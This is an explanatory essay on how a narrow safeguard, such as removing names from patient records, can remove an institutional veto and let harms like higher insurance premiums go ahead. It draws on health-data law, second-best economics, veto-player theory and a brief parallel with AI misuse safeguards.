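# When a narrow technical safeguard removes a broader institutional check

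## Safeguards, objections and vetoes

Many projects that could harm people first need permission from a body such as a hospital's ethics board, a data regulator, or the committee that decides whether a technology company releases a product. A refusal often rests on one main reason, and engineers can sometimes remove that reason. The project then goes ahead and may cause other harms that the refusal had been preventing, including some that nobody had mentioned. Critics of privacy technology, and more recently of AI safety work, have argued that a safeguard that works as intended can therefore leave people worse off than the refusal did.

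### The hospital's records

A city hospital wants to sell the records of 300,000 former patients to a data company. Under the hospital's rules, the ethics board that approves research on people must also approve sales of data. The board refuses because the files contain names and addresses, so anyone at the company could look up a neighbour's psychiatric admission.

The hospital's technicians delete the names and replace each address with a neighbourhood, so nobody can work out who the patients are. The board has no objection left and agrees to the sale. The company calculates how often people in each neighbourhood fall seriously ill and sells the figures to insurers. Two years later, a household in the neighbourhood with the most illness pays a fifth more for life insurance than a similar household across the river. Some of the people paying extra have never been to the hospital.

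Deleting the names was a *narrow safeguard*, a technical measure that reduces one specified harm of a project and leaves its other effects unchanged. The technicians did everything the board had asked, so "narrow" is not a criticism of their work.

The ethics board is an *institutional check*, a body, rule or required consent that can stop or alter a project. It also holds a *veto*, the power of one party to stop a project by refusing to agree. If the board could only insist on changes to the contract, it would still be a check but would have no veto, because the hospital could always sell in the end.

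While the board refused, the insurers had no neighbourhood figures. The refusal kept premiums from rising, although nobody on the board was thinking about insurance. This is *incidental protection*, the prevention of a harm that was not the reason for the veto. Once the sale goes through, the higher premiums become *residual harm*, the harm a project still does when the safeguard works as intended. If the technicians had botched the deletion and a patient's name had got out, the safeguard would have failed, which is a different problem with different remedies.

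The case shows only that the board based its decision on one harm, although the sale had several effects. It doesn't show whether the board should have kept refusing. Households across the river may be paying less than before, and the city might use the same figures to decide where to open a clinic. A veto blocks good uses like these along with the bad ones.

### Why objections are narrow

Bodies like the board often have little choice about the grounds on which they refuse, so it may be unfair to blame the board for a lack of imagination.

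American ethics boards, called institutional review boards, work under federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the Department of Health and Human Services, a board may approve a study, require changes to it or disapprove it, and officials of the institution may not approve a study that the board has not approved. The grounds for this veto are limited. A board weighs risks to the people studied against the expected benefits, but it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The Common Rule governs research, so it would not cover the hospital's sale itself. Still, a board member who applied its criteria and foresaw neighbourhood pricing would have trouble recording that concern under them. The rule also covers private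 information only where someone could readily tell whose it is, so removing names can end the board's role.

A board that disapproves a study must also give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. This is fair to investigators, who would otherwise have to guess what had gone wrong. It also shows the hospital what to change to get approval. If the board objects to identification, the hospital can fix that problem and resubmit the study. If the board then refused again because of insurance prices, it would seem to have hidden its real reason the first time.

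In 1999, English judges considered a sale much like the hospital's. Two years earlier, Source Informatics had launched a service that told drug companies what family doctors were prescribing. According to *Processing Anonymous Data*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, the company gave pharmacists software that copied prescription details without anything to identify the patient, and paid them for the data. The Department of Health advised health authorities that handing over the data was still a breach of confidence unless the patient or the doctor had consented. The High Court agreed in May 1999, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in December.

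The appeal judges held that the law of confidence exists to protect the patient's privacy. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), a law firm's summary of the judgment, their test was whether the proposed use would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. They thought it should not, because the patient's privacy was safe. The drug companies wanted the data to target their marketing, and the court refused to consider whether this might raise the National Health Service's spending on medicines.

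The Department plainly cared about it, or about something close to it. In April 2000 the health minister Gisela Stuart told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 2000) that the government remained concerned about commercial uses of anonymised health data "that may not be in the public interest". The order of events differs from the hospital's, since Source Informatics had built in anonymisation from the start and the Department denied that it was enough. But the Department had argued its case on confidentiality, and when it lost, it had no legal basis for pursuing its other concern.

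Unlike a hospital board, a government can try to give itself a new legal ground for a veto. Ministers put a clause into their next health bill that would let them regulate the use of patient information, anonymised or not. Its explanatory notes gave the example of banning uses "detrimental to the operation of the NHS". In the Commons debate of February 2001, also in Hansard, the opposition's Liam Fox objected that such a power could stop cancer charities from surveying how access to treatment varies from place to place. Peter Brand, a family doctor and MP, also opposed the power, although he thought it improper for a drug company to work out a doctor's prescribing habits so that it could target its promotion at that doctor. Fox's objection is serious because a veto that can be used on any ground will block criticism of its holder as well as preventing more of the residual harm.

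Objections also settle on one harm because it is easier to prove. Anyone can see whether a file contains a patient's name, and if the name has been removed, an expert can try to recover it. Harm done through prices or marketing is much harder to trace to a particular set of data.

A British dispute over hospital records shows the difference. In February 2014 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the NHS Information Centre, a public body that held hospital data for England, had sold 13 years of records covering 47 million patients to a society of actuaries, the statisticians who calculate insurance prices. The Week's *NHS hospital records of nearly 50m patients sold to insurers* repeated the newspaper's claim that most customers under 50 had faced higher premiums as a result. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA 2014), whose research was at issue, disputed the story, saying that nobody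 could identify individuals from the data and that its paper had not recommended any change in prices. It added that many consumers consider accurate pricing fairer, in effect denying that such pricing would be a harm.

The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which succeeded the Information Centre, was more apologetic. Its spokeswoman said in National Health Executive's *Lack of ‘scrutiny’ allowed patient data to be sold to insurers* (2014) the old body should have looked harder at the request. She also stressed that the data had not included full postcodes or dates of birth, and that the actuaries had studied general variations in critical illness rather than individual premiums.

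The investigations that followed examined whether individuals could be identified. Sir Nick Partridge, a director of the HSCIC, led a review of the old body's data releases between 2005 and 2013. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) counted 3,059 releases, 588 of them to private companies, and reported that no individual had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality. Partridge's *Summary of HSCIC progress against the review recommendations*, published in November 2014, mentions six further investigations, which focused on the risk of identification. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, found no evidence in the cases he looked into that anyone had been identified or was likely to be.

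That is reassuring about the privacy of names, but it doesn't show whether the data affected premiums. To find that out, an investigator would have needed the insurers' pricing models and an estimate of what people would have paid otherwise. The absence of complaints also means little, because customers whose premiums go up can't trace the increase to a hospital file and so have nothing specific to complain about.

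British policy came to consider the purpose of a data release as well as whether patients could be identified. The Department of Health said in 2014 that a release like the one to the actuaries would no longer be possible, because applicants now had to show a clear benefit to health or to the health system. The Care Act of the same year put a similar test into law, but only for potentially identifiable data. Ahead of the Act, the HSCIC asked three reinsurance companies to delete potentially identifiable data that they still legally held. Some in the industry were defensive at first, but Partridge writes that the companies came to recognise that "they can use anonymous data to produce the analyses they want". The change was progress for patients worried about exposure, but it did not address concerns about the analyses themselves.

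The people who bear the residual harm may have no say in the decision. In the invented case, the board looks after the hospital's patients because the records are theirs, but nobody speaks for the residents who pay more without ever having been patients. The privacy scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum describe the general problem in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014). Their example is the American retailer Target, which studied the purchases of the few customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, learned which shopping habits went with pregnancy, and then looked for those habits in everybody else. Target could then infer pregnancy even among customers who had told it nothing. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few people who disclose information determine what a company can infer about everyone else.

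Ethics boards could take a wider view of whom they protect. SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimise research risks to people who are not research subjects. It notes that many boards already consider such risks regularly, so practice is less narrow than the regulations alone would suggest. The committee also acknowledges legitimate concerns about over-reach. It is unclear whether a higher insurance premium years later would count as a research risk or as one of the long-range effects that boards should leave aside.

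People who would benefit from a project can go unheard in the same way. Richards (2000) reported in *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data* that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and the Medical Research Council, which funds medical research, supported Source Informatics in its challenge to the Department of Health. Neither body's job was to promote drug sales, but a ruling that even anonymised data were confidential would have affected much more than marketing.

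### Where the question arises

The longest record comes from anonymised data, which have been changed so that no one can reasonably identify the people described. Many privacy laws stop applying once data are anonymised. *Commercializing Personal Health Information*, a study of documents about Canadian databases that hold millions of anonymised patient records, warns that using these records may still let companies target patients with similar characteristics and may contribute to problematic drug promotion.

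Differential privacy is a more exact tool. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a published result. It is one of the privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which are methods for using data while hiding some of it. Advocates recommend these technologies partly because they get stalled projects moving. The *PETs Adoption Guide* from CDEI, a British government advisory body on data ethics, says that a project may be "blocked completely" if its risks are too high, and that PETs can "help tip the scales in favour of sharing".

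The third field is artificial intelligence. Developers hold back some of their most capable models until they have misuse safeguards that stop the models from helping with specified dangerous tasks, such as a filter on requests about biological weapons. Once the safeguards are in place, customers can use the model for everything the safeguards do not cover.

Privacy scholars described the pattern first. Barocas and Nissenbaum wrote in 2014 that consent and anonymity had become the "sole gatekeepers" of privacy, so that once a company has anonymised its data "virtually any information practice becomes permissible" and nobody has to judge whether the practice is legitimate. They thought better anonymisation would not help, because the harms that concerned them do not depend on names. They considered medicine a better model because a board of experts weighs a study's value before any patient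 signs a consent form. The hospital case reflects less well on ethics boards, and the limits in the Common Rule suggest that Barocas and Nissenbaum's view of these boards holds for some harms but not others.

Later critics turned to privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). In *Why PETs may not always be our friends*, Elizabeth Renieris warned that relying on them too heavily risks making privacy "the handmaiden of surveillance". A research fellow at the Open Data Institute in London asks what else is at stake if one supposes that privacy can be guaranteed. In November 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar argument about AI in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He argued that company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy a system while problems they understand remain open, so solving those problems brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the ones they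 do not understand.

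## How meeting one objection can raise total harm

The privacy critics and Dai were making the same argument in different fields. It has five premises:

1. A party with a veto refuses a project because of one harm, A.
2. The refusal also prevents another harm, B, which was not the reason for it.
3. A safeguard reduces A to a level the objector will accept, so the objector agrees to the project.
4. Nobody else who could stop the project acts on B.
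5. B and what remains of A together outweigh the project's benefit.

If all five are true, and the objector would otherwise have kept refusing, the safeguard leaves people worse off overall.

In the hospital's case, A is the exposure of patients' names and B is the rise in premiums. The board objected only to A. If it had also distrusted the buyer, it would have blocked the sale even with the names deleted.

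Nobody may end up acting on B, for several reasons. An insurance regulator might have the power to stop the sale but never hear of it. The board might foresee the higher premiums but work under rules that require it to ignore such effects. Or there may be no body with power over that kind of harm. These situations need different remedies, and telling a regulator about a sale is much easier than creating one.

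The hardest thing to establish is usually whether the harms outweigh the benefit. Higher premiums on one side of the river partly pay for lower ones on the other, so much of B might cancel out if we only add up the money. Someone who thinks B is large has to give a reason, such as that the households that lose are poorer, or that sick people will start avoiding the hospital. Others will object to adding up gains and losses at all, because they think a gain to the data company cannot make up for a loss to residents who never agreed to anything.

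### A worked example

Suppose that a project's benefit and harms are all measured on one scale. The benefit is 12, harm A is 10 and harm B is 14. The board will tolerate A up to 3, and the safeguard brings it down to 1.

If the board blocks the project, the result is 0. If the project goes ahead, the result is 12 − 1 − 14 = −3 with the safeguard and 12 − 10 − 14 = −12 without it. The safeguard makes the project far less harmful, but people are still worse off than if the board had blocked it.

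That comparison takes for granted that the refusal would have lasted. Let p be the probability that it would have. Without the safeguard, the result is 0 with probability p and −12 otherwise, which averages −12(1 − p). With the safeguard, the project goes ahead and the result is −3. So the safeguard changes the expected result by

−3 + 12(1 − p) = 9 − 12p

which is negative only when p is above 0.75. If the veto was certain to hold, the safeguard costs 3. If the project was going ahead regardless, the safeguard saves 9, because it cuts A from 10 to 1 and changes nothing else.

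If B is instead 5, the project is worth 6 with the safeguard and −3 without it, and the safeguard changes the expected result by 6 + 3(1 − p). This is at least 6 for any p, so the safeguard always helps. A board that kept refusing the project would deprive people of a benefit worth 6.

| Harm B | Result with safeguard | Result without safeguard | When the safeguard does net damage |
|---|---|---|---|
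| 5 | 6 | −3 | never |
| 12 | −1 | −10 | p above 0.90 |
| 14 | −3 | −12 | p above 0.75 |
| 20 | −9 | −18 | p above 0.50 |

The safeguarded project is worth having if B is below 11, which is the benefit minus the remaining harm from A. When B is just above 11, the safeguard does damage only if the veto was almost sure to hold.

Once a safeguard is good enough to win the board's agreement, any further reduction in A is pure gain. If the technicians had stopped as soon as they reached the board's limit, leaving A at 3, the released project would come out at −5, and the safeguard would do net damage whenever p was above about 0.58.

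### The theory of the second best

Correcting one fault among several can make the overall outcome worse. Economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published this result in 1956 as the general theory of second best. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) goes through the mathematics.

An economy produces n goods. A function F gives the total welfare from any combination of them, and a function G limits which combinations the economy can produce. Write Fi for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Gi for the productive capacity that the extra amount uses up. When welfare is as high as it can be, every good i satisfies

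Fi / Fn = Gi / Gn

where good n serves as the standard of comparison. The rate at which consumers could swap the two goods without losing welfare equals the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other.

Suppose now that something, such as a monopoly, keeps good 1 from meeting this condition, so that F1 / Fn = k × G1 / Gn, with k different from 1. Lipsey and Lancaster looked for the highest welfare attainable with that obstacle in place. For each of the other goods they found a new condition,

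Fi / Fn = ci × Gi / Gn

where ci depends on how good i interacts with goods 1 and n, and usually differs from 1. The old rule for good 2 was right only while every other market was working properly.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, gives an example from trade. A small country makes good X and imports Y and Z. The duty on Z is fixed, and the government must choose the duty on Y. Abolishing the duty on Y isn't always best, even though duties distort what people buy, because the duty on Z already pushes people towards X. If people tend to use Y together with X, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z, because it discourages them from buying so much X. If they use Y with Z, the government should subsidise Y. If Y is a substitute for both, the best duty is between zero and the duty on Z.

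The second-best lesson applies to safeguards even though its proof does not. In the worked example the harms add up, so cutting A by 9 improves a released project by 9 whatever the size of B. Wiens explains that the ordinary rules still hold when the parts of a problem are separable in roughly this way, and Lipsey agrees that parts of an economy that don't affect each other create no second-best problem. The board's decision connects A to B. B does not occur while A is above 3, but all of it occurs once A falls to 3 and the board allows the release. Lipsey and Lancaster assumed smooth functions, in which a small change to the goods makes only a small change to welfare, whereas here a small improvement in the safeguard can take the total from 0 to −5.

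Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 theorem does not prove that safeguards backfire. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether it proves even the more common claim that getting as close as possible to an unreachable ideal is not the best policy. The theorem does give the hospital a reason to check what else a fix will change. Whether the fix does harm depends on who can stop the project and why.

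### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The *winset* of the status quo is the set of alternatives that could replace it, given what all the veto players prefer. When the winset is empty, the status quo remains.

The hospital and its ethics board must both agree to a sale. At first, the only sale on offer includes patients' names, and the board prefers no sale. Deleting the names creates an option that both prefer to no sale, so the board can approve it in good conscience without changing its views.

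Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of changes every player would accept over the status quo, because any change that suits four players must also suit the first three. Adding a player may not shrink the winset, though. A second committee that also cared only about names would accept the sale without names, while one that cared about premiums would block it. In one of Tsebelis's diagrams, three players must agree, one shifts position, and the status quo survives because there is still no change that all three would accept. Likewise, a safeguard that satisfies the ethics board changes nothing if an insurance regulator still refuses.

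Tsebelis's later work helps to explain why safeguards tend to be narrow. In *Veto Players* (2002), he points out that whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal will choose the version they like best among those the others would accept. The hospital could offer only to delete the names, or it could also forbid the buyer to use the figures for insurance pricing. The board would accept either. If the company pays more for data it can use freely, the hospital will offer the first version, and the board has no grounds to insist on the second. This can happen even if the technicians thought of the wider safeguard and were ready to build it.

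### Effects that look similar

If the hospital's safeguard fails and patients' names get out, A is back near 10 and the total is near −12. Better deletion would prevent that. In the worked example, though, the total would still be −2 even if the safeguard were perfect and A were 0.

*Risk compensation* is harder to distinguish from this problem, because there too a safeguard works as designed, but people take more risks because they feel safer, which undoes some of the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that seat belts encourage reckless driving. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, he recalled asking his research assistant to estimate what the American death rate would have been without the safety rules of 1966. The assistant could find no benefit from the rules, and Peltzman concluded that they had caused more accidents.

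Other researchers disagreed about the size of the effect. Peltzman had concluded that extra deaths outside the car cancelled the lives saved inside it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted this conclusion with studies that had found large reductions in deaths among drivers and passengers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety equipment appeared to "swamp" it.

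Evidence from medicine is just as mixed. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from smart devices to follow Americans before and after local mask orders. People under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more often, though the researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* reviews research on whether men circumcised to reduce their risk of HIV then take more sexual risks. Some studies found possible signs of this, but a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies found none for at least two years after the procedure.

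In all these cases, the people who are protected change their own behaviour. The hospital's patients behave as before when the technicians delete their names; it is the board that changes, because it stops refusing. Drivers adjust their speed by degrees, and the evidence suggests that they usually lose only part of the safety gained from the seat belt. A board that drops its veto allows all of B at once, so the loss can easily exceed the gain. Neither the reassuring seat-belt studies nor Peltzman's more alarming results are a good basis for estimating the harm in a case like the hospital's.

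Some organisations adopt safeguards for show. The hospital might replace names with patient numbers and then send the company the list that matches the numbers to the names. If the board approved that sale, it would be making a mistake by its own standard, which a competent technical adviser could have prevented. An organisation can also announce a safeguard for show after its managers have already decided to go ahead. In that case, even a genuine safeguard doesn't remove a refusal, because there wasn't one.

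Privacy technology can also do harm of its own. CDEI warns that bad actors could use it to process data covertly in harmful or unethical ways. Such a safeguard isn't strictly narrow, because it makes the project's other effects harder for outsiders to see, and people are unlikely to object to effects they cannot see.

### Objections

Many vetoes are weaker than they look. A company that fails to persuade one hospital can try another, and a new chief executive can replace a stubborn committee. The Department of Health resisted Source Informatics only until the Court of Appeal ruled against it. People also disagree about whether AI developers would hold back a model over an unsolved problem.

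The worked example accounts for this through p, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Someone who can't decide between 0.5 and 0.9 may use the average, 0.7, because the expected result is linear in p. At 0.7, the safeguard is slightly beneficial even when B is 14. The same arithmetic applies to a veto that only delays a project. If the project would run for ten years and the board could have delayed it for the first six, p is in effect 0.6, assuming the harms and benefits arrive evenly over time. The safeguard then does more good in the last four years than harm in the first six.

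This objection therefore defeats the argument in many cases, and anyone who uses the argument needs some evidence that the refusal would have lasted. The fact that somebody once objected is very weak evidence. Stronger evidence might be a legal power to refuse, a history of refusing similar requests, or the lack of any other way for the project to proceed.

Vetoes also stop useful projects, and a safeguard rarely unlocks just one project, so it should be judged by everything it lets through. Suppose the same method of deleting names would release a hundred blocked sales that would all have stayed blocked without it. Some are useful, with B at 14 and a net gain of 6 each, and the rest are harmful, with B at 5 and a net harm of 3 each. The method then does net harm only if more than two-thirds of the sales are harmful.

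That is a good reason not to defend a blanket refusal, and also a reason to have someone review B. A reviewer who could separate the two kinds of sale would keep the gain of 6 and avoid the loss of 3. Tsebelis declines to say whether obstacles to change are good or bad in general, because that depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. Whether it is good to block a particular sale likewise depends on whether the situation without it is better.

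A more principled complaint is that nobody gave the ethics board the authority to protect insurance customers. On this view, if the board's refusal kept premiums down, that was luck, and the hospital is entitled to a decision based on the grounds the rules allow.

That is right about what the board may do. Once its ground for refusing is gone, it should approve the sale or openly ask for wider powers. But a harm is no smaller because the person preventing it had no mandate to do so. Suppose a farmer's fence keeps his cattle in and also happens to keep children off a railway line. If he sells the cattle, he may take the fence down, but the town still has a good reason to put up its own, preferably before his comes down. Similarly, the board has no right to keep refusing just because its refusals happened to prevent harm, but whoever is responsible for insurance has a reason to act before the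 sale.

This kind of luck is sometimes partly designed. Tsebelis quotes James Madison, who defended a second legislative chamber by arguing that two dissimilar bodies are less likely to join in "sinister combinations". Madison expected a bad bill to fail in one of the chambers, even if he couldn't say which one would stop it or why. The comparison with ethics boards is limited, because they don't have a legislature's freedom to reject a proposal for any reason. Still, it suggests that designers of an approval system can legitimately count on different bodies refusing for different reasons, provided those bodies have broad authority.

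Finally, the argument can sound like an excuse for withholding things that help. According to this objection, engineers should build a safeguard if it protects patients, and if other people then behave badly, those people are to blame. The history of HIV prevention shows how damaging it can be to resist a safeguard because of how people might respond to it. Some doctors and officials worried that people taking PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection, would take more sexual risks. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue that such fears are closely tied to moral judgements about sex and attempts to control it. They wanted the field to move away from its focus on risk compensation, even though a growing number of studies described a rise in other infections.

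PrEP differs from the hospital's safeguard in that the people who take the drug get its main benefit, whereas many of the residents who pay higher premiums were never patients and gain nothing from the deletion of the names. Still, the objection has force, and economists have argued over a similar point. Yew-Kwang Ng held that a government that knows too little to tell which departure from the ideal rules would help should follow those rules, market by market. Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that Ng's assumptions favour leaving things as they are, whatever the starting point, because under them a blind move in either direction loses more on average than it gains. Lipsey then drops the assumption that losses always grow faster than gains, and concludes that there is no general presumption either way.

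A presumption is easier to justify for safeguards, because a safeguard has a definite benefit whenever the project would have gone ahead anyway. With the figures above and an even chance that the veto would have held, the safeguard does net damage only if B exceeds 20, which is twice the harm the board was worried about. Someone who knows little about B or the veto should generally build the safeguard.

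Withholding the data is seldom the best option, even when B is large. Suppose the hospital deletes the names and also bans insurance pricing in the contract. The ban cuts B from 14 to 4, but it also lowers the benefit from 12 to 9 because the company gets less out of the data. The total is 9 − 1 − 4 = 4, which is better than refusing to sell and much better than selling with deletion alone. However, it is difficult to find someone who can insist on the ban.

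### Four questions for each case

The answers to four questions determine whether a real case fits the argument. The Source Informatics dispute shows how to apply these questions, and that the answers aren't always clear-cut.

1. **Who held the veto, and on what ground?** The Department of Health, on the ground of confidentiality, though its power to stop the sale was only as good as its reading of the law.
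2. **Did the safeguard meet that ground?** The Department thought not, but the Court of Appeal decided that it did.
3. **Did the project go ahead because of the safeguard?** There was no earlier refusal for the safeguard to overcome, but a sale of named records would very probably have lost in court.
4. **Who could still object to what remained?** Nobody with a legal ground for doing so, which is why ministers asked Parliament for a new one.

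## How removing names takes data out of review

In the Source Informatics case, the appeal judges found no breach of confidence once nobody could identify the patients. Similarly, American and European data rules impose many duties on organisations that hold information about people, but most of these duties end once the people are no longer identifiable. Some of the duties gave people wide powers to object and others gave them very little power, so how much people lose varies a good deal between sets of rules.

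### Health records in the United States

US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors handle patient records under the Privacy Rule, which the federal health department wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A hospital may use a record to treat the patient, collect payment and run its own operations. It needs the patient's written authorisation for other purposes, with some exceptions such as public health reporting. If it wants to sell the record, the authorisation must state that the hospital will be paid.

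If the invented hospital were American, it would therefore need a signature from each of the 300,000 patients to sell its named records. Any patient could refuse without giving a reason. Patients' veto over their own records would be broader than the ethics board's, because a patient could object to the buyer or to insurers in general.

De-identification ends this veto, and the hospital doesn't need the patients' permission to carry it out. The rule offers two methods. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, which John D. Cook's *The 18 HIPAA Safe Harbor identifiers explained* goes through for companies that find them confusing:

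- names, full-face photographs, and fingerprints or other biometric data
- places smaller than a state, and dates other than the year (ages over 89 go into a single group)
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device numbers, and any other unique number, characteristic or code

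The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient.

The invented hospital replaced each address with a neighbourhood, which is smaller than a state, so its file would fail Safe Harbor and need the second method, expert determination. A statistician or similar specialist must find that "the risk is very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. John D. Cook, a consultant who does this work, quotes the regulation's phrase in *HIPAA De-identification Expert*.

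This expert has to consider who the buyer is and what other files the buyer holds, but only to judge whether the buyer could identify patients. An expert who learned that the buyer planned to supply insurers would have no grounds to withhold the certificate.

TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains that the Privacy Rule no longer protects the data once either method has succeeded. The hospital can sell the file without authorisation and need not limit it to what the buyer requires. Patients have no right to see or correct the buyer's copy, to learn who received it, or to be told about a leak. They keep their rights over the original record at the hospital.

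The Privacy Rule also allows hospitals to share a limited data set, which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers but can keep towns, postcodes and dates. A recipient may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, and must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. A cancer researcher can often work within these terms, but a company that wants to use the data to price insurance can't. The company therefore has more to gain from full de-identification, which also removes the limit on purposes.

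### Research on people

An American ethics board has authority under the Common Rule only if a study involves a "human subject". This limit developed in stages. According to a National Academies history of the wording, the 1974 regulations did not provide exemptions for any research they covered. By 1981 the definition of a human subject referred to "identifiable private information".

*Protection of Human Subjects* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) sets out the current rule. If the researcher gets information or samples by interacting with a living person, that person is a human subject, even if the researcher discards the name at once. If the researcher only obtains existing information or samples, the person they came from is a human subject only if the researcher can readily identify that person. If the researcher cannot, the study does not need the board's approval.

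Suppose a hospital keeps tissue left over from operations and sends numbered samples to a geneticist. Under guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, her work doesn't count as research on human subjects if nobody collected the samples for her project and the hospital has agreed never to give her the key linking the numbers to patients. She doesn't need the patients' consent, and no board checks whether she has kept risks low or chosen her subjects fairly, or follows the study after it begins. A separate exemption covers a researcher who reads named records but writes down nothing that identifies anyone, and who doesn't contact the patients or try to re-identify them.

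In 2015 federal agencies proposed to treat all research on human samples as research on human subjects, even if the samples carried no names. They dropped the proposal from the 2017 final rule after many researchers objected. The revised rule does require consent forms for studies that collect identifiable data or samples to disclose whether researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the material without asking. Volunteers who object can then decline to join, but the surgical patients get no such form because they never joined a study.

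Insurance customers lose less protection than it might seem when a board no longer reviews the research. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research among the research risks they weigh, and this wording has been in the regulations since 1981.

Under the exclusion, the board can still act on harm from the study itself, such as when a careless letter reveals a diagnosis to a patient's family. The exclusion is also lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but should not count the harm people later do with that knowledge against the study.

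If a researcher asked to calculate illness rates by neighbourhood from named records, the board could insist on encryption or refuse because the file might leak, but it should not refuse because insurers will raise premiums. When the researcher removes the names, the board no longer reviews the study. The residents lose a review that happened to hinder the insurers, although its purpose was not to protect them from higher premiums.

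That weakens the argument without defeating it, since the refusal still gave incidental protection. But boards would probably often have allowed the research, which favours removing the names. Boards can ask for changes instead of refusing, and they can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver, which is easy to argue for 300,000 old records.

Where researchers must get consent, it is a wider check than board review, because a volunteer may refuse for any reason, including the research's long-range effects. People do care what researchers study, as the Havasupai tribe's dispute with Arizona State University over its members' blood samples shows. The broadest power that de-identification removes under the Common Rule is therefore the power to refuse, which belongs to the people who supply the data.

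SACHRP's recommendation that boards consider people outside a study applies only when a board reviews the study. A study of de-identified records may never be reviewed, so the recommendation would not apply to the neighbourhood study even if every board in the country adopted it.

### The European boundary

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. If nobody could reasonably identify the person, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

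Replacing names with codes usually doesn't make data anonymous. The GDPR calls this *pseudonymisation* when someone separately keeps the key linking codes to names, and treats it as a security measure for data that remain personal. Anonymising a file is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it.

More legal protections end at this boundary than at either of the American ones. An organisation that holds personal data needs a legal ground for using them, such as consent, and must meet stricter conditions for health data. It must tell people what it is doing with their data, collect data only for specified and legitimate purposes, and not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. People can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many cases, object or demand deletion. Before a high-risk use, the organisation must assess the risks to the "rights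 and freedoms of natural persons", a phrase broad enough to include people who are not in the data. A regulator can ban a use that breaks these rules.

European regulators could therefore have considered a use close to insurance pricing, at least while the records were identifiable. The GDPR is lenient about reusing data for statistics, but another recital is based on the assumption that nobody will use the results to support decisions about particular people. Setting a household's premium looks like such a decision. Once the records are anonymised, a regulator can no longer raise this issue when the hospital sells the file.

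Some protection returns when an insurer attaches a neighbourhood figure to a named customer, because the insurer is then using that customer's personal data. The customer can ask where the figure came from, and the insurer would have to name the data company if it knew. But the data company holds only anonymous figures, so it would not have to answer the customer's questions about the hospital.

| | HIPAA Privacy Rule | Common Rule | GDPR |
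|---|---|---|---|
| When the data fall outside | The holder removes 18 identifiers and knows of no way to identify anyone, or an expert finds the risk very small | The researcher did not deal with the people and cannot readily tell who they are | Nobody can identify the people by means reasonably likely to be used |
| Main duties that end | Authorisation for sale and other uses, minimum necessary use, access to the data, notice of leaks | Board approval, consent, continuing oversight | Legal basis, purpose limits, notice, access, objection, deletion, risk assessment |
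| Who might have objected to insurance pricing | Any patient whose authorisation the hospital needed | Any patient whose consent the researcher needed, but hardly the board | Patients, and a regulator on grounds of purpose or fairness |

### Synthetic patients

Software can go further than deleting names by generating records of invented patients. It measures the statistical patterns in real records, such as how often kidney disease accompanies diabetes at each age, and produces artificial records with similar patterns. In September 2025 *Nature* reported that institutions in Canada, the United States and Italy were letting researchers use AI-generated data of this kind without approval from an ethics board.

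Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) runs a commercial platform that makes synthetic data from its hospitals' records. The university's guide, *MDClone*, describes the result as "fully anonymized" and available "without the need for IRB or HIPAA approval". Randi Foraker, a researcher there, explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data* that the computed records "no longer constitute human subjects data". This follows fairly directly from the Common Rule, because an artificial patient is not a living individual and the researcher who downloads the file never obtains a real patient's record.

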